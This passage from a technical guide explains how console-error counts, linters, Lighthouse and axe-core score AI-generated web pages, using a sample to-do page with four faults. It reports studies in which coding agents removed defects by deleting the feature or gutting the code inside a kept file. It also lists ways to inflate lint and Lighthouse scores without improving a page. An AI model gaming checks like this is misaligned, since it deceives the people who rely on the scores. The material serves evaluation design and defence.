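None of these figures measures how many logged errors are harmless. An uncaught exception in the page's own code is still worth investigating, but an empty log is only weak evidence that the page works.

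### The sample page

Assuming the scorer has dealt with the favicon, the sample to-do list logs nothing when it loads. It scores 100 under the WebCoderBench rule, 1 under the WebGen-R1 rule and 10 out of 10 on the WebCompass item.

If the scorer keeps recording and clicks Export, the browser logs an error because `taskList` does not exist. One error in 300 lines lowers the WebCoderBench score from 100 to 33 and the WebGen-R1 score from 1 to 0. A second click logs the error again and lowers the WebCoderBench score to 0, unless the scorer counts distinct errors. Clicking Delete logs nothing, and the pale labels and the 2 MB photograph cause no errors either. If the model had put the Export code inside a `try` block with an empty `catch`, the page would keep its WebCoderBench score of 100 even though Export would still not work.

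## Reading the source with linters

The faulty Export code in the sample page logs an error only when somebody clicks the button. A linter can find the same fault without opening the page, because it works on the source code. The resulting score depends heavily on which rules the scorer switches on.

### How a linter finds an undeclared variable

Here is a shortened version of the Export code:

```javascript
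const tasks = [];
function exportTasks() {
  return JSON.stringify(taskList);
}
```

ESLint, the most widely used linter for JavaScript, handles it in four steps:

1. Parse. ESLint turns the text into a syntax tree, in which each node is one piece of code. The function contains a return statement, which contains a call to `JSON.stringify`, which contains the name `taskList`. If a bracket is missing, ESLint reports a parsing error and goes no further with that file.
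2. Collect names. It lists the names that the code declares (`tasks` and `exportTasks`) and adds those that the language and the browser provide, such as `JSON`.
3. Visit the nodes. ESLint walks through the tree and applies each rule to the kinds of node it concerns. The rule `no-undef` looks up every name the code uses, and `taskList` is not on the list.
4. Report. The output gives the rule (`no-undef`), the place (line 3, column 25), a message and a severity.

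Pylint, a Python linter that several studies use, also builds a syntax tree and applies a set of rules that users can extend (*ReCatcher*, 2025).

ESLint's configuration sets each rule's severity to "off", "warn" or "error". By default, the ESLint command fails if it finds any errors and succeeds if it finds only warnings. A scorer that uses this pass-or-fail result therefore ignores warnings, while one that counts messages may include them.

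Configuration mistakes cause false alarms. If the scorer does not configure ESLint for browser code, `no-undef` reports every use of `document`. It also reports a charting library that the page loads through a separate script tag, unless the configuration lists the library's name. If the HTML calls `exportTasks` from an `onclick` attribute, another rule reports the function as unused, because ESLint checks only the script.

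### Linters, type checkers and validators

Each of the three languages in a page has its own linter:

| Linter | Language | A rule that points to a likely bug | A rule of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESLint | JavaScript, and TypeScript through a plugin | an object has the same key twice | use `const` for variables that never change |
| Stylelint | CSS | a colour code is invalid | write `#ffffff` as `#fff` |
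| HTMLHint | HTML | two elements share an ID | write tag names in lower case |

Plugins extend ESLint to other matters, such as accessibility.

WebCoderBench (Liu et al.) chooses the linter by file extension. This is a problem for single-file pages, where the JavaScript sits inside an `.html` file. ESLint checks that code only if the scorer extracts it first or installs a plugin that does so, and the published description of the lint metric mentions neither.

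A type checker goes further than a linter by working out what kind of value each expression holds and comparing uses across files. It can therefore flag code that reads `task.titel` when tasks only have a `title`. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), GitHub reports that most compilation failures in model-written code are type-check errors.

An error can go undetected when the linter leaves it to a type checker that never runs. The starter template that Jiang and colleagues give their model includes the recommended ESLint rules for TypeScript, which turn off `no-undef` because the type checker is expected to catch undeclared names. But the template's build command is `vite build`, which removes the type annotations without checking them. A scorer that relied on the linter and the build would therefore miss an undeclared `taskList` unless it also ran the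 type checker.

An HTML validator checks the page against the HTML standard, so the scorer cannot choose the rules. For example, it reports a `<div>` inside a `<p>`, which the standard forbids and browsers silently rearrange. HTMLHint checks only part of the standard and also enforces some conventions that the standard leaves optional, such as lower-case tag names.

### The choice of rules decides the score

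WebCoderBench scores lint findings with the same formula as console errors. It subtracts 20 points for each finding per 1,000 lines, so code with five findings per 1,000 lines scores 0. Console errors are rare enough that this strict formula still shows some differences between pages, but linters can report hundreds of findings on working code.

Suppose a 1,000-line JavaScript file contains one undeclared variable, three unused variables, six declarations with the old keyword `var`, and 140 strings in single quotes where the configuration requires double quotes. Its score depends on the rules:

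| Rules switched on | Findings | Score | Score once the undeclared variable is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely bugs only | 1 | 80 | 100 |
| the same, plus unused variables | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| the same, plus `var` and quotation marks | 150 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strictest configuration, fixing the only real bug leaves the score at 0. ESLint can automatically correct quotation marks and most uses of `var`. If it cleared all 146 of those findings, the score would rise to 20, even though the bug would remain.

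These densities are realistic. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) reports Pylint results for 65,663 Python programs written by 73 models. For ten representative models, programs that passed all their tests had between 27 and 131 findings per 100 lines, depending on the model and the difficulty of the task. Even the lowest figure is more than 50 times the density at which the WebCoderBench formula reaches 0. For nine of the ten models, most of the findings concerned coding conventions. Liu and colleagues exclude some rules from WebCoderBench's count but do not publish the list, so readers cannot tell whether a low lint score reflects bugs or style issues such as the choice of quotation marks.

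Jiang and colleagues instead define a pass-or-fail measure, the lint and dependency pass rate, which is the share of projects that pass static analysis with a tool such as ESLint and whose libraries install automatically. Because the rate combines both conditions, a low value does not show which one failed. If the scorer uses the template's own configuration, one unused import fails a working site, but the undeclared `taskList` passes.

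### What linters find in model-written JavaScript

In the largest study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits (saved code changes) that five AI coding assistants had made in 6,299 public projects. They ran ESLint on the JavaScript and TypeScript files, Pylint on the Python files and a security scanner on both, before and after each commit. They counted a finding as new only if it was on a line the commit had changed. The researchers checked 99 findings by hand and judged 85.9% to be real.

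About 9% of the commits introduced at least one finding. Of the 484,366 findings, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it, and 6.0% were correctness problems. In JavaScript and TypeScript, the most common findings were unused variables or parameters (13.6% of findings in those languages) and inner variables with the same name as an outer one (8.9%), neither of which a user would notice.

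All 23,856 findings of undefined variables came from Python files. The assistants likely made this mistake in JavaScript too, so the ESLint configuration probably had the rule switched off. If so, the study would have missed every fault like the one in the sample page's Export code.

The study has no comparable human code, so it cannot show whether the assistants do worse than people. *AIRA* (2026) does make that comparison, and its TypeScript results show how much a single file can change such averages. AI-attributed files averaged 0.15 serious findings each, and human-written files averaged 0.32. But one human-written file accounted for 22 of the 32 serious findings in human code. Without that file, the human average falls to 0.10, below the AI average.

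### Whether lint findings predict failures

No published study appears to test whether lint findings on front-end code predict failed tests or lower human ratings. The nearest evidence is WebCoderBench's table of average scores, where GPT-5-High has the lowest lint score of the 12 models but ranks first overall, and GPT-4o has the highest but ranks last. Across the models, lint score correlates at −0.62 with functional alignment, the judge model's estimate of how many requested functions the code contains. Without GPT-4o, the correlation is −0.84.

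Ranking these models by average lint score would put the one that best met the requests last, possibly because models that attempt more features write denser code, which breaks more rules per line. This does not mean that lint findings improve a page, and the models' averages differ by only about 0.4 standard deviations of individual page scores.

Results from Jiang and colleagues are weak evidence in the other direction. When their model generated 32 answers per request during training instead of 2, the lint and dependency pass rate rose, and functional success increased from 22.39% to 34.79%. The render ratio and the appearance score also rose, so the higher lint rate may just be part of a general improvement.

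Huang and colleagues compared passing and failing programs, though in Python rather than front-end code. The two groups overlapped strongly in Pylint's errors and warnings, which should point to faulty behaviour, and differed more clearly in findings about conventions. The relationship between findings and correctness also depends on the tasks. Models that solved more problems tended to have fewer findings on HumanEval, a second benchmark, but more findings about conventions and code structure on LiveCodeBench, the main one.

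The weak link is unsurprising, since a linter does not render the page, click on anything or compare the code with the request. It cannot detect that two buttons overlap, that a total is wrong or that the user asked for a calendar and got a table. Static analysis also misses many errors in the code itself. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tested it on generated code that had to use libraries, where models often call functions that do not exist. The tools detected between 16% and 70% of all errors, depending on the model and the dataset. After inspecting the remaining cases by hand, the researchers estimated that the upper limit for any static method was between 48.5% and 77%.

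### Lint findings as feedback

Findings can be more useful to a coding agent than to a ranking, because they identify the line to fix. The best measurement comes from *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), which planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects and asked three Claude models to repair them, with five runs per change. The agent reviewed the change alone in one condition and received findings from a commercial checker in the other, with the location and goal of each repair. A run counted as a success only if the defects were gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there.

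| Model | Alone | With findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

These gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary linter. Most of the defects broke project-specific rules, such as which parts of the code may import which others. Nine free tools in their standard configurations, including ESLint, found only 8 of the 31 defects. The checker also belongs to Wynter's company, and only two of the study's 30 changes were in TypeScript.

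Agents sometimes removed a defect by deleting the new feature that contained it, which is relevant to any lint score. Working alone, Fable 5.1 did this in 44 of 125 runs. Counting only whether the defect was gone would have given it 80% instead of 45%. When given the checker's findings, the three models still deleted the feature in 19, 29 and 17 of 125 runs. These numbers fell to 7, 2 and 0 once the checker also reported deleted files. In 21 Python repairs across the whole study, the agent got round that check by keeping the file and deleting the behaviour inside it.

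An incomplete report can also make an agent do worse. One change had broken four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed the reported call and stopped, although it had repaired the whole defect every time without the checker.

### Lint findings as a filter and a reward

Model developers also use linters on training data. *Infinite-Instruct* (2025) reports that Llama 3's developers ran parsers and linters over generated code to catch syntax errors, uninitialised variables and missing imports. Filtering for these errors is easier to defend than using a lint score, which can depend on style choices such as the type of quotation mark.

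For reinforcement learning, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on Python problems and compared five rewards. One came from static checking and another from running tests. This table shows the share of HumanEval problems that each model then solved:

| Model | Before training | Static-checking reward | Test reward |
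|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% | 67.7% | 59.1% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% | 73.8% | 68.3% |

Static checking cut training time by up to half for some models, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that it is a strong alternative to tests. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Seed-Coder's gain on HumanEval amounts to one problem out of 164. A cruder reward, which checked only whether the code parsed, lowered DiffuCoder's score from 65.2% to 49.4%. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards on execution whenever tests or a compiler are available.

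Neither result transfers directly to web pages, where open-ended requests have no ready-made tests and a page can be free of findings because it does very little. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes rewarding each edit by how it changes the number of compiler and type-checker messages, which gives an agent credit for partial progress. But a reward based only on that number would also reward deleting the code that caused the messages, and Zhang's reward includes a separate term for the safety of the edit.

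### Raising the score without improving the page

The simplest way to cheat a linter is with a comment. `/* eslint-disable */` at the top of a file turns off every ESLint rule for that file, and `/* global taskList */` makes ESLint treat the undeclared variable as declared. Such comments can also be legitimate. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents that add types to old JavaScript insert a suppression comment when they cannot remove a type error without changing what the code does, and they mark real bugs for a person to review. A scorer cannot easily tell these cases from cheating, but it can run ESLint with `--no-inline-config` to ignore all such comments. The scorer should also supply its own configuration file, since a model that writes the whole project could otherwise exclude every file from checking.

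Other methods leave no comment to look for:

- Delete the feature, as Wynter's agents did. A page without an Export button has no undeclared variable.
- Leave functions empty. ESLint's recommended JavaScript rules do not report an empty function. They do report an empty `catch` block, which can hide errors from the console, but a comment inside the block satisfies the rule.
- Make the file longer. Padding dilutes lint findings just as it dilutes console errors.
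- Change the code so that the rule no longer applies. If the model writes `window.taskList` instead of `taskList`, the lint finding disappears. So does the console error, because JavaScript returns "undefined" for a missing property instead of throwing an exception. Export would then save a useless file.

Testing a list of required features after each repair guards against all of these except padding, which breaks no feature, but it requires operating the page. An easier precaution is to report the number of lines and functions alongside the number of findings. A sudden drop in all three suggests a deleted feature, and a jump in the number of lines suggests padding.

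### The sample page

If the scorer extracts the script from the HTML file and turns on `no-undef`, ESLint reports `taskList` and its line number. This detects fault (c) without anyone having to click Export. With only the rules for likely bugs enabled, the page has one finding in 300 lines and scores 33.

The linters find none of the other three faults. A button with no code behind it is valid HTML, and no standard rule requires a button to do anything. The 2 MB photograph appears in the source only as a file name. Stylelint's standard configuration does report the pale label colour, but only because `#aaaaaa` can be shortened to `#aaa`. That second finding would lower the page's score from 33 to 0, although correcting it would not change the colour.

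## Lighthouse scores for speed and good practice

Unlike a linter, Lighthouse can detect the oversized photograph on the sample page. It loads the page, estimates how long the photograph would take to appear on a phone with a slow connection, and combines that time with four other measurements into a performance score from 0 to 100. A separate score covers good practice. Both scores are easy to collect, but most small generated pages score so well that the differences between pages mean little.

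### What happens during a run

A single HTML file first needs a local web server, because Lighthouse does not open files from disk. With the default settings, a run then has four steps:

1. Load and record. Chrome opens the page at full speed, and Lighthouse saves a trace, a timed log of every download, script and screen update.
2. Simulate. Lighthouse calculates from the trace how the same page would have loaded on a slower phone and network.
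3. Audit. Small tests called audits go through the collected data. Each one checks a single matter and returns a pass, a fail or a score.
4. Combine. Lighthouse sorts the audits into categories and computes a weighted average for most of them.

Lighthouse therefore calculates the effect of a slow network. Its throttling notes give the defaults as a 150-millisecond delay per round trip and a download speed of 1.6 megabits per second, about as fast as a poor 4G connection. Zeunert (2021), who founded the site-monitoring company DebugBear, traced the calculation through the program. Lighthouse first works out which downloads and scripts must finish before the page can appear. For example, the first paint may need a stylesheet, which in turn needs the HTML file. Lighthouse then calculates how long this chain would take on the slow network, usually multiplying the length of each processor task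 by four.

It isn't always clear which files delay the page, so Lighthouse makes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate and averages them. In Zeunert's example, the main content of the Philippine health department's website appeared after 2.4 seconds in the recording. The two estimates for a slow phone were 10.0 and 13.6 seconds, so Lighthouse reported 11.8.

Simulation cut test time from about 40 seconds to about 16 and made results steadier. It also introduces errors. Lighthouse uses each server's median response time, so the estimate is too low when one essential file is slow and the others on the same server are fast. This matters less for generated pages on a local server, where every response is almost immediate. Their simulated loading times depend mostly on the number and size of the files and the work the scripts do.

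### The five performance metrics

Only the metrics in the last column of this table count towards the current performance score. The earlier weights come from Google's *What's New in Lighthouse 6.0* and *How Lighthouse calculates your overall Performance score*.

| Metric | What it measures | Version 6 | Version 8 | Since version 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Blocking Time | how long scripts keep the page from responding | 25% | 30% | 30% |
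| Largest Contentful Paint | when the largest text block or image in the window appears | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cumulative Layout Shift | how much visible content jumps about | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| First Contentful Paint | when anything at all appears | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Speed Index | how quickly the window fills with content | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Time to Interactive | when the page responds reliably | 15% | 10% | none |

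Total Blocking Time counts only the part of each script task beyond 50 milliseconds. A task that takes 40 milliseconds on the scorer's machine becomes 160 when Lighthouse multiplies it by four, so it adds 110 milliseconds of blocking. If the machine is busy and the task takes 60 milliseconds, it adds 190.

Cumulative Layout Shift has no unit. For each jump, the browser multiplies the share of the window that the moving content touches by the distance it moves, as a share of the window's height or width. Suppose a list fills half of the window and moves down by a fifth of the window's height when a banner loads. The list's old and new positions together cover 70% of the window, so the shift is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The browser adds up jumps that occur in quick succession, and the largest total becomes the score. Lighthouse takes this figure from the real load, not the simulation. On a local server,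 an image may arrive before the browser has drawn anything, so the jump that a visitor with a slow connection would notice never occurs.

According to DebugBear, the weights have stayed the same through Lighthouse 13. NewReleases' *npm lighthouse 13.4.1* (2026), which covers a July 2026 release, lists no changes to performance scoring. Google's scoring page still shows the tables for versions 8 and 10 together, so it is easy to copy an outdated weight.

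Lighthouse 13 changed the advice that accompanies the score. Google (2025) merged many older performance audits into new ones called insights and removed the old ones from the report's data. The old audits never counted directly towards the score, but a scoring program that looks them up by name will no longer find them.

Lighthouse has long scored search engine optimisation, or how well search engines can find and read a page, alongside performance, accessibility and best practices. Version 13.3.0 also added agentic browsing to the default settings, according to NewReleases' *npm lighthouse 13.3.0*. This category checks how easily an AI agent can use the page, for instance whether every button has a name that a program can read. According to Google's *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring*, it reports the share of checks passed and has no score from 0 to 100. A scorer that averages "all Lighthouse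 categories" therefore has to leave it out or convert it. Including it would count layout shift twice, because that metric is one of its checks and already counts towards the performance score.

### From seconds to a score

Lighthouse converts each metric into a score using a curve defined by two values, one that scores 90 and one that scores 50. The source code of Chromium (2024), the open-source project behind Chrome, sets these values at 2.5 and 4 seconds for Largest Contentful Paint on a phone. For layout shift, they are 0.1 and 0.25.

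The curve is the upper tail of a log-normal distribution, a bell curve in the logarithm of the value. Chromium includes a copy of Lighthouse's formula, which amounts to this:

score = 100 × ½ erfc(0.906 × ln(*x* ÷ *m*) ÷ ln(*m* ÷ *g*))

Here *x* is the measured value, *m* is the value that scores 50, *g* is the value that scores 90, and erfc is the complementary error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. The constant 0.906 makes the score 90 when *x* equals *g*.

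For a Largest Contentful Paint of 3 seconds, ln(3 ÷ 4) is −0.288 and ln(4 ÷ 2.5) is 0.470. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by 0.906 gives −0.555, and half of erfc(−0.555) is 0.784. The metric scores 78. If the other four metrics are perfect, the performance score is 75 + 0.25 × 78.4 = 94.6, which Lighthouse rounds to 95. The same calculation for other times gives:

| Largest Contentful Paint | Metric score | Performance score if all else is perfect |
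|---|---|---|
| 1.6 s | 99 | 99.8 |
| 2 s | 97 | 99.3 |
| 2.5 s | 90 | 97.5 |
| 3 s | 78 | 94.6 |
| 4 s | 50 | 87.5 |
| 6 s | 13 | 78.4 |
| 10 s | 1 | 75.2 |

One very bad metric can lower the score by no more than its weight, so a page whose main image takes a minute to load can still score 75. Google colours scores of 90 or more green and scores below 50 red, so a page can be green overall even if its main image takes more than 3 seconds to load.

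According to Google, the scoring curves come from measurements of real websites, and only the fastest quarter of those sites reach the value that earns a 50, so a 50 does not mean average. The value that earns a 90 corresponds to the fastest 8%. For Largest Contentful Paint and layout shift, however, the values in the source code are the same round numbers that Google uses as its general limits for "good" and "poor" pages.

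The curve also depends on the device. In desktop mode, green ends at 1.2 seconds and red begins at 2.4, according to Google's *Largest Contentful Paint*. With those limits, the formula gives a time of 3 seconds a score of 34, compared with 78 in mobile mode. The simulated desktop has a faster network and processor, so the same page will usually load sooner in that mode, but the two scores are not comparable. Anyone publishing a Lighthouse score needs to include the mode and version.

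### Why small pages bunch near the top

A typical generated page in a single file does very well on this test. A 12-kilobyte file takes 0.06 seconds to download at 1.6 megabits per second. Even with several 150-millisecond round trips to open the connection, the text can appear in under a second. If the page has no large images and runs few scripts, its largest element is a block of text that appears with everything else, scripts don't block the page, and the layout doesn't shift.

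The scoring curve then shrinks the remaining differences. A page that shows its main content after 0.8 seconds scores practically 100 for that metric, and one that takes twice as long scores 99, which lowers the performance score by less than a quarter of a point. The ranking of such pages depends on rounding and chance. A model may get a very high average performance score only because it writes short pages.

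Pages that load files from other servers lose points because each new server requires a new connection, which takes several simulated round trips, and the files take time to download. Suppose a page loads a 300-kilobyte charting library from a public content server, with a script tag in its head. The browser must fetch and run the script before it can draw anything below the tag. The download takes 1.5 seconds in the simulation. With the connection time added, the main content might appear after 2.6 seconds instead of 0.7, and its score falls from 100 to 88. The same delay also worsens First Contentful Paint and Speed Index. A model that answers a request for a dashboard with a real charting library can therefore score lower than one that draws a few coloured boxes.

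If the scorer's sandbox blocks internet access, the effect may reverse. The request for the library fails immediately, the rest of the page appears early, and the performance score can be higher than if the charts had loaded. For projects, the scorer should audit the production build, because development servers often send code in many separate, uncompressed files, which is slow on the simulated network.

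### The best-practices category

The best-practices category contains audits that have little to do with speed, such as whether the page uses a secure connection, avoids browser features due for removal and shows images without distorting them. A small page on a local server has few chances to fail these audits, so best-practices scores also tend to be high.

Google's *Browser errors were logged to the console* explains that one of the audits flags every browser error in the console log. A scorer that already counts console errors and then adds the best-practices score therefore penalises the same fault twice. It may penalise the fault a third time, because another audit covers the Issues panel in Chrome's developer tools, where failed network requests can appear, according to DebugBear. WebCoderBench uses both a console-error metric and Lighthouse, so its scores could include this overlap.

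Like the WebGen-R1 rule, the audit either passes or fails, so padding and repeated messages don't change the result. But it is one audit among many, and failing it usually lowers the score by only a few points out of 100, however serious the error. The simplest way to avoid counting errors twice is to switch the audit off in Lighthouse's settings and keep the separate count, which the scorer can filter and weight.

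A Lighthouse run of the usual kind clicks nothing, so this audit also misses errors that need a click.

Like lint findings, failed audits can serve as feedback. According to Google's *Automate Lighthouse audits with AI agents*, a coding agent can now run Lighthouse itself through Chrome's developer tools.

### How much the score varies

The performance score can change between runs even when the page has not. Google's *Lighthouse Variability* lists the causes, which include network traffic, server load, other programs on the test machine and random differences in how the browser schedules its work. Simulation removes most of the variation caused by the network but only part of that caused by the machine. It does not remove variation from pages that behave differently each time, for example by showing a random picture.

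In *Towards Representative Web Performance Measurements with Google Lighthouse*, Heričko, Šumak and Brdnik measured the effect at the University of Maribor in July 2021. They chose ten websites at random from a list of the 500 most popular and audited each in batches of 1, 5, 10 and 100 runs. They ran all the audits on one computer on the same day, using Lighthouse 7.3 in desktop mode.

| Site | Single run | Median of 5 | Median of 100 | Highest minus lowest of 100 |
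|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | 87 | 92 | 92 | 21 |
| Amazon India | 86 | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Bola | 40 | 43 | 44 | 14 |
| Freepik | 89 | 89 | 89 | 7 |
| IKEA | 99 | 99 | 99 | 5 |
| Mercari | 28 | 34 | 33.5 | 21 |
| Shopify | 98 | 98 | 98 | 5 |
| Unsplash | 94 | 94 | 94 | 4 |
| Wix | 77 | 72 | 73 | 23 |
| Zendesk | 75 | 86 | 87 | 13 |

The single run differed from the median of 100 runs by up to 12 points, while the median of five differed by at most one. Heričko and colleagues recommend five runs and prefer the median to the mean because a single odd run hardly changes it. They found no difference between the medians of 5, 10 and 100 runs in a statistical test, but with batches as small as five the test would probably have missed a modest one, so the closeness of the medians in the table is better evidence.

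Google makes a similar recommendation in its documentation and describes the median of five runs as "twice as stable" as one run. This roughly matches the theoretical result for normally distributed scores, where the standard deviation of the median of five is about 54% of that of a single score.

The same page describes a simpler method, running Lighthouse up to five times until the tested page passes. This may suit a developer who wants to avoid false alarms, but it's a poor way to compare models because it rewards lucky runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five averages 3.5 points above the true mean, while a page whose score never changes gains nothing.

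Generated pages on a local server should vary less than these live sites, which had advertisements, distant servers and changing content. The three sites with medians of 94 or more had the smallest ranges, probably in part because the curve is flat near the top. Random variation largely cancels out in a benchmark that averages several hundred pages, so one run per page may be enough. Repeated runs matter more when the scorer compares two individual pages or discards every page below some threshold. At 16 seconds a run, testing 10,000 pages takes about 44 hours of browser time with one run per page and about 220 hours with five.

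Running many browsers in parallel on one machine saves time, but Google warns that it distorts the results because the browsers compete for the processor. These errors don't cancel out if one model's pages run when the machine is busier. Different machines can also give consistently different scores, and Lighthouse's developers advise testing everything in one consistent environment. Changing the test settings can also shift the scores of unchanged websites. In December 2024, according to Google's *Release Notes*, the company adjusted the simulated processor speed of PageSpeed Insights, which runs Lighthouse on Google's servers, and expected mobile scores for blocking time to rise as a result.

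### Lab scores and real users

A Lighthouse score comes from one simulated visit. Google also collects loading times from people who use Chrome and publishes them as the Chrome User Experience Report. Google's *How the Core Web Vitals metrics thresholds were defined* classifies a page as good if at least three quarters of visits meet each of three limits: the main content appears within 2.5 seconds, the page responds to clicks and key presses within 200 milliseconds, and the layout shift score is no more than 0.1.

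The two kinds of data agree only moderately. A contributor to the discussion *Correlating Lighthouse scores to page-level CrUX data*, from the time of Lighthouse 7, compared Lighthouse scores with the share of real visits that met Google's limits. The rank correlation was about 0.53 for Largest Contentful Paint, 0.39 for layout shift and 0.16 for the delay before a page responds to its first click. The contributor argued that none of these correlations should be close to 1, because the score combines several metrics. A site that shows its main image early but takes half a second to respond to clicks should score lower than one that shows its image slightly later but responds at once. The low correlation for clicks is understandable because Lighthouse has no information about when real visitors click. Layout shift counted for only 5% of the score in that version, so its correlation may be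 higher today.

*How To Hack Your Google Lighthouse Scores In 2024* (Alam-Naylor, 2024) cites a 2021 finding by Philip Walton that almost half of the pages with a Lighthouse score of 100 failed Google's limits for real visits. Real visitors scroll, click and use old phones, and their data counts a layout jump against the page even if it happens a minute after loading. When Lighthouse and real-user data disagree about how long the main content takes to load, Google's guidance is that the real-user data is probably more accurate.

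Newly generated pages have no visitors, so a scorer cannot make this check and has only the lab score. The lab score is most trustworthy for comparing two versions of the same page in the same set-up, because most of the simulation's errors affect both versions alike. It is weaker evidence that one model's pages would feel faster to users than another's, especially when the pages have different features.

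### Raising the score without helping users

Alam-Naylor tried to get good scores for bad pages. One test page contained only a heading, which a script replaced with the real text after ten seconds. Lighthouse had finished measuring by then, so the heading counted as the main content and the page scored 100, even when the heading was a single full stop. Using small pictures instead of the heading did not work, apparently because Lighthouse ignores images with very little detail.

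On another page, a script added text that moved the existing content, causing a layout shift of 0.143. By the formula above, that shift scores 78 on the metric and lowers the performance score by about five points. Alam-Naylor made the script wait five seconds, and the score rose to 100, although text that moves while someone is reading it is arguably worse than text that moves during loading. A third page ignored all clicks and key presses for its first five seconds and also scored 100 for performance. Total Blocking Time measures whether scripts keep the browser busy, and that page's scripts switched input off without doing so.

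Some tricks for raising the score depend on which element is the largest. In 2021, developers at the property company RentPath enlarged the thumbnail images on a page so that one of them replaced a slow map tile as the largest element. This raised the performance score by 17 points, although the map loaded no faster. A page can also score too low by accident. The chat service Discord shows a simple loading screen first, but Lighthouse treated a large item behind that screen as the main content and gave the page a score of 29. Speed Index is harder to manipulate because it tracks how the whole window fills.

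None of this is evidence that language models use such tricks. A model can score well much more easily by leaving things out. Using fewer pictures, fewer scripts and no outside libraries raises the performance score. That is sensible on a page that doesn't need them, but the score also rises when the user asked for a photo gallery and the omissions harm the page.

Delays are easier to catch, because the scorer can take one screenshot when Lighthouse finishes and another ten or fifteen seconds later, then inspect any page that changed a lot in between. Lighthouse's "timespan" mode also helps, because it measures over a period the scorer chooses. In that mode, Alam-Naylor's delayed page had a layout shift of about 0.186, so the delay no longer hid the shift. If a script or an agent operates the page during the timespan, the measurement also includes jumps that follow a click. Recording the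 number of images and the total download size next to the score helps reveal pages that are fast only because they are nearly empty.

### The sample page

The heavy photograph is the only one of the four faults that affects the performance score. At 1.6 megabits per second, 2 megabytes take 10 seconds to download. The photograph is the largest element, so Largest Contentful Paint comes to a little over 10 seconds and earns about 1 point out of 100. If the other metrics are perfect, the page scores 75. If the page doesn't reserve space for the photograph, the list may jump down when the photograph loads, and the page would then lose points for layout shift too.

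The result depends on the simulated network. In desktop mode, which assumes about 10 megabits per second, the photograph arrives in less than 2 seconds and the page scores a little over 90. Without simulation, the local server delivers the photograph almost instantly and the fault no longer affects the score. Either compressing the photograph to 150 kilobytes or deleting it would bring the mobile score close to 100.

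The best-practices score misses both broken buttons. The pale labels have no effect on either score, because Lighthouse tests contrast in its accessibility category.

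## Auditing accessibility

Lighthouse's accessibility category runs rules from axe-core. Those rules test parts of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the standard behind many accessibility laws. Automated audits find some faults very reliably, such as text with too little contrast, but miss others almost entirely, such as a form that nobody can complete with a keyboard.

### Success criteria and the rules that test them

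*AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) summarises the four principles of WCAG: people must be able to perceive, operate and understand a page, and it must work with a wide range of technologies. Each principle breaks down into success criteria, which are testable statements at level A (the minimum), AA or AAA. Version 2.1 has 78 criteria. Most audits aim for level AA, which requires meeting 50 of them, including all those at level A. Criterion 1.1.1, for example, requires every meaningful image to have a text alternative that a screen reader (a program that reads the page aloud) can use.

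Many criteria are too broad for a program to test directly, so axe-core uses narrower rules. One of them, `button-name`, requires every button to have a name that a screen reader can announce. A run has four steps:

1. Load. The scorer adds axe-core to the page after the browser has built the DOM.
2. Select. For each rule, axe-core picks out the relevant elements, in this case the buttons.
3. Test. It works out each button's name from the text inside the button or from attributes such as `aria-label`. An icon button with neither has no name and fails.
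4. Report. Each result is a violation, a pass, "incomplete" (a person has to decide) or "inapplicable". A violation comes with the elements concerned and an impact level, from minor to critical.

An axe-core audit covers only the current state of the page, so it cannot test the contents of a dialog that opens on a click until the dialog is open.

### Working out a contrast ratio

Criterion 1.4.3 sets a minimum contrast between text and background. WCAG calculates contrast from relative luminance, a measure of how much light a colour gives off, from 0 for black to 1 for white:

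contrast ratio = (*L*₁ + 0.05) ÷ (*L*₂ + 0.05)

Here *L*₁ belongs to the lighter colour and *L*₂ to the darker one. On the sample page the background is white, so *L*₁ is 1. The label colour, `#aaaaaa`, has the value 170 out of 255 for red, green and blue, or 0.667. A screen's light output doesn't rise in proportion to this value, so WCAG converts it:

((0.667 + 0.055) ÷ 1.055)^2.4 = 0.402

The luminance is a weighted sum of the three converted values (0.2126 for red, 0.7152 for green and 0.0722 for blue). In a grey all three are equal, so *L*₂ is that shared value, 0.402. The contrast ratio is 1.05 ÷ 0.452 = 2.32.

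Level AA requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5, according to MetricSpot's *Lighthouse accessibility failures*, or 3 for large text. The labels fail by a wide margin. The lightest grey that reaches 4.5 on white is `#767676`, with a ratio of 4.54.

Text over a photograph or a gradient has no single background colour, so axe-core usually marks its contrast check "incomplete". A scorer that counts only violations will penalise pale text on a white background but not the same text on a bright photograph, where it may be even harder to read.

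### From audits to a Lighthouse score

Lighthouse turns a selection of axe-core's rules into audits. Unlighthouse's *Lighthouse Accessibility Audit Guide* gives the formula:

score = 100 × total weight of passed audits ÷ total weight of scored audits that apply to the page

Google's *Lighthouse accessibility score* lists the audits' weights, which follow axe-core's impact levels. The audits for missing alt text, unnamed buttons and unlabelled form fields each have a weight of 10, those for poor contrast and a missing page title each have 7, and the one for headings that skip a level has 3. Only the contrast audit fails on the sample page, so if the audits that apply have a total weight of 105, the page scores 98 ÷ 105, or 93 out of 100.

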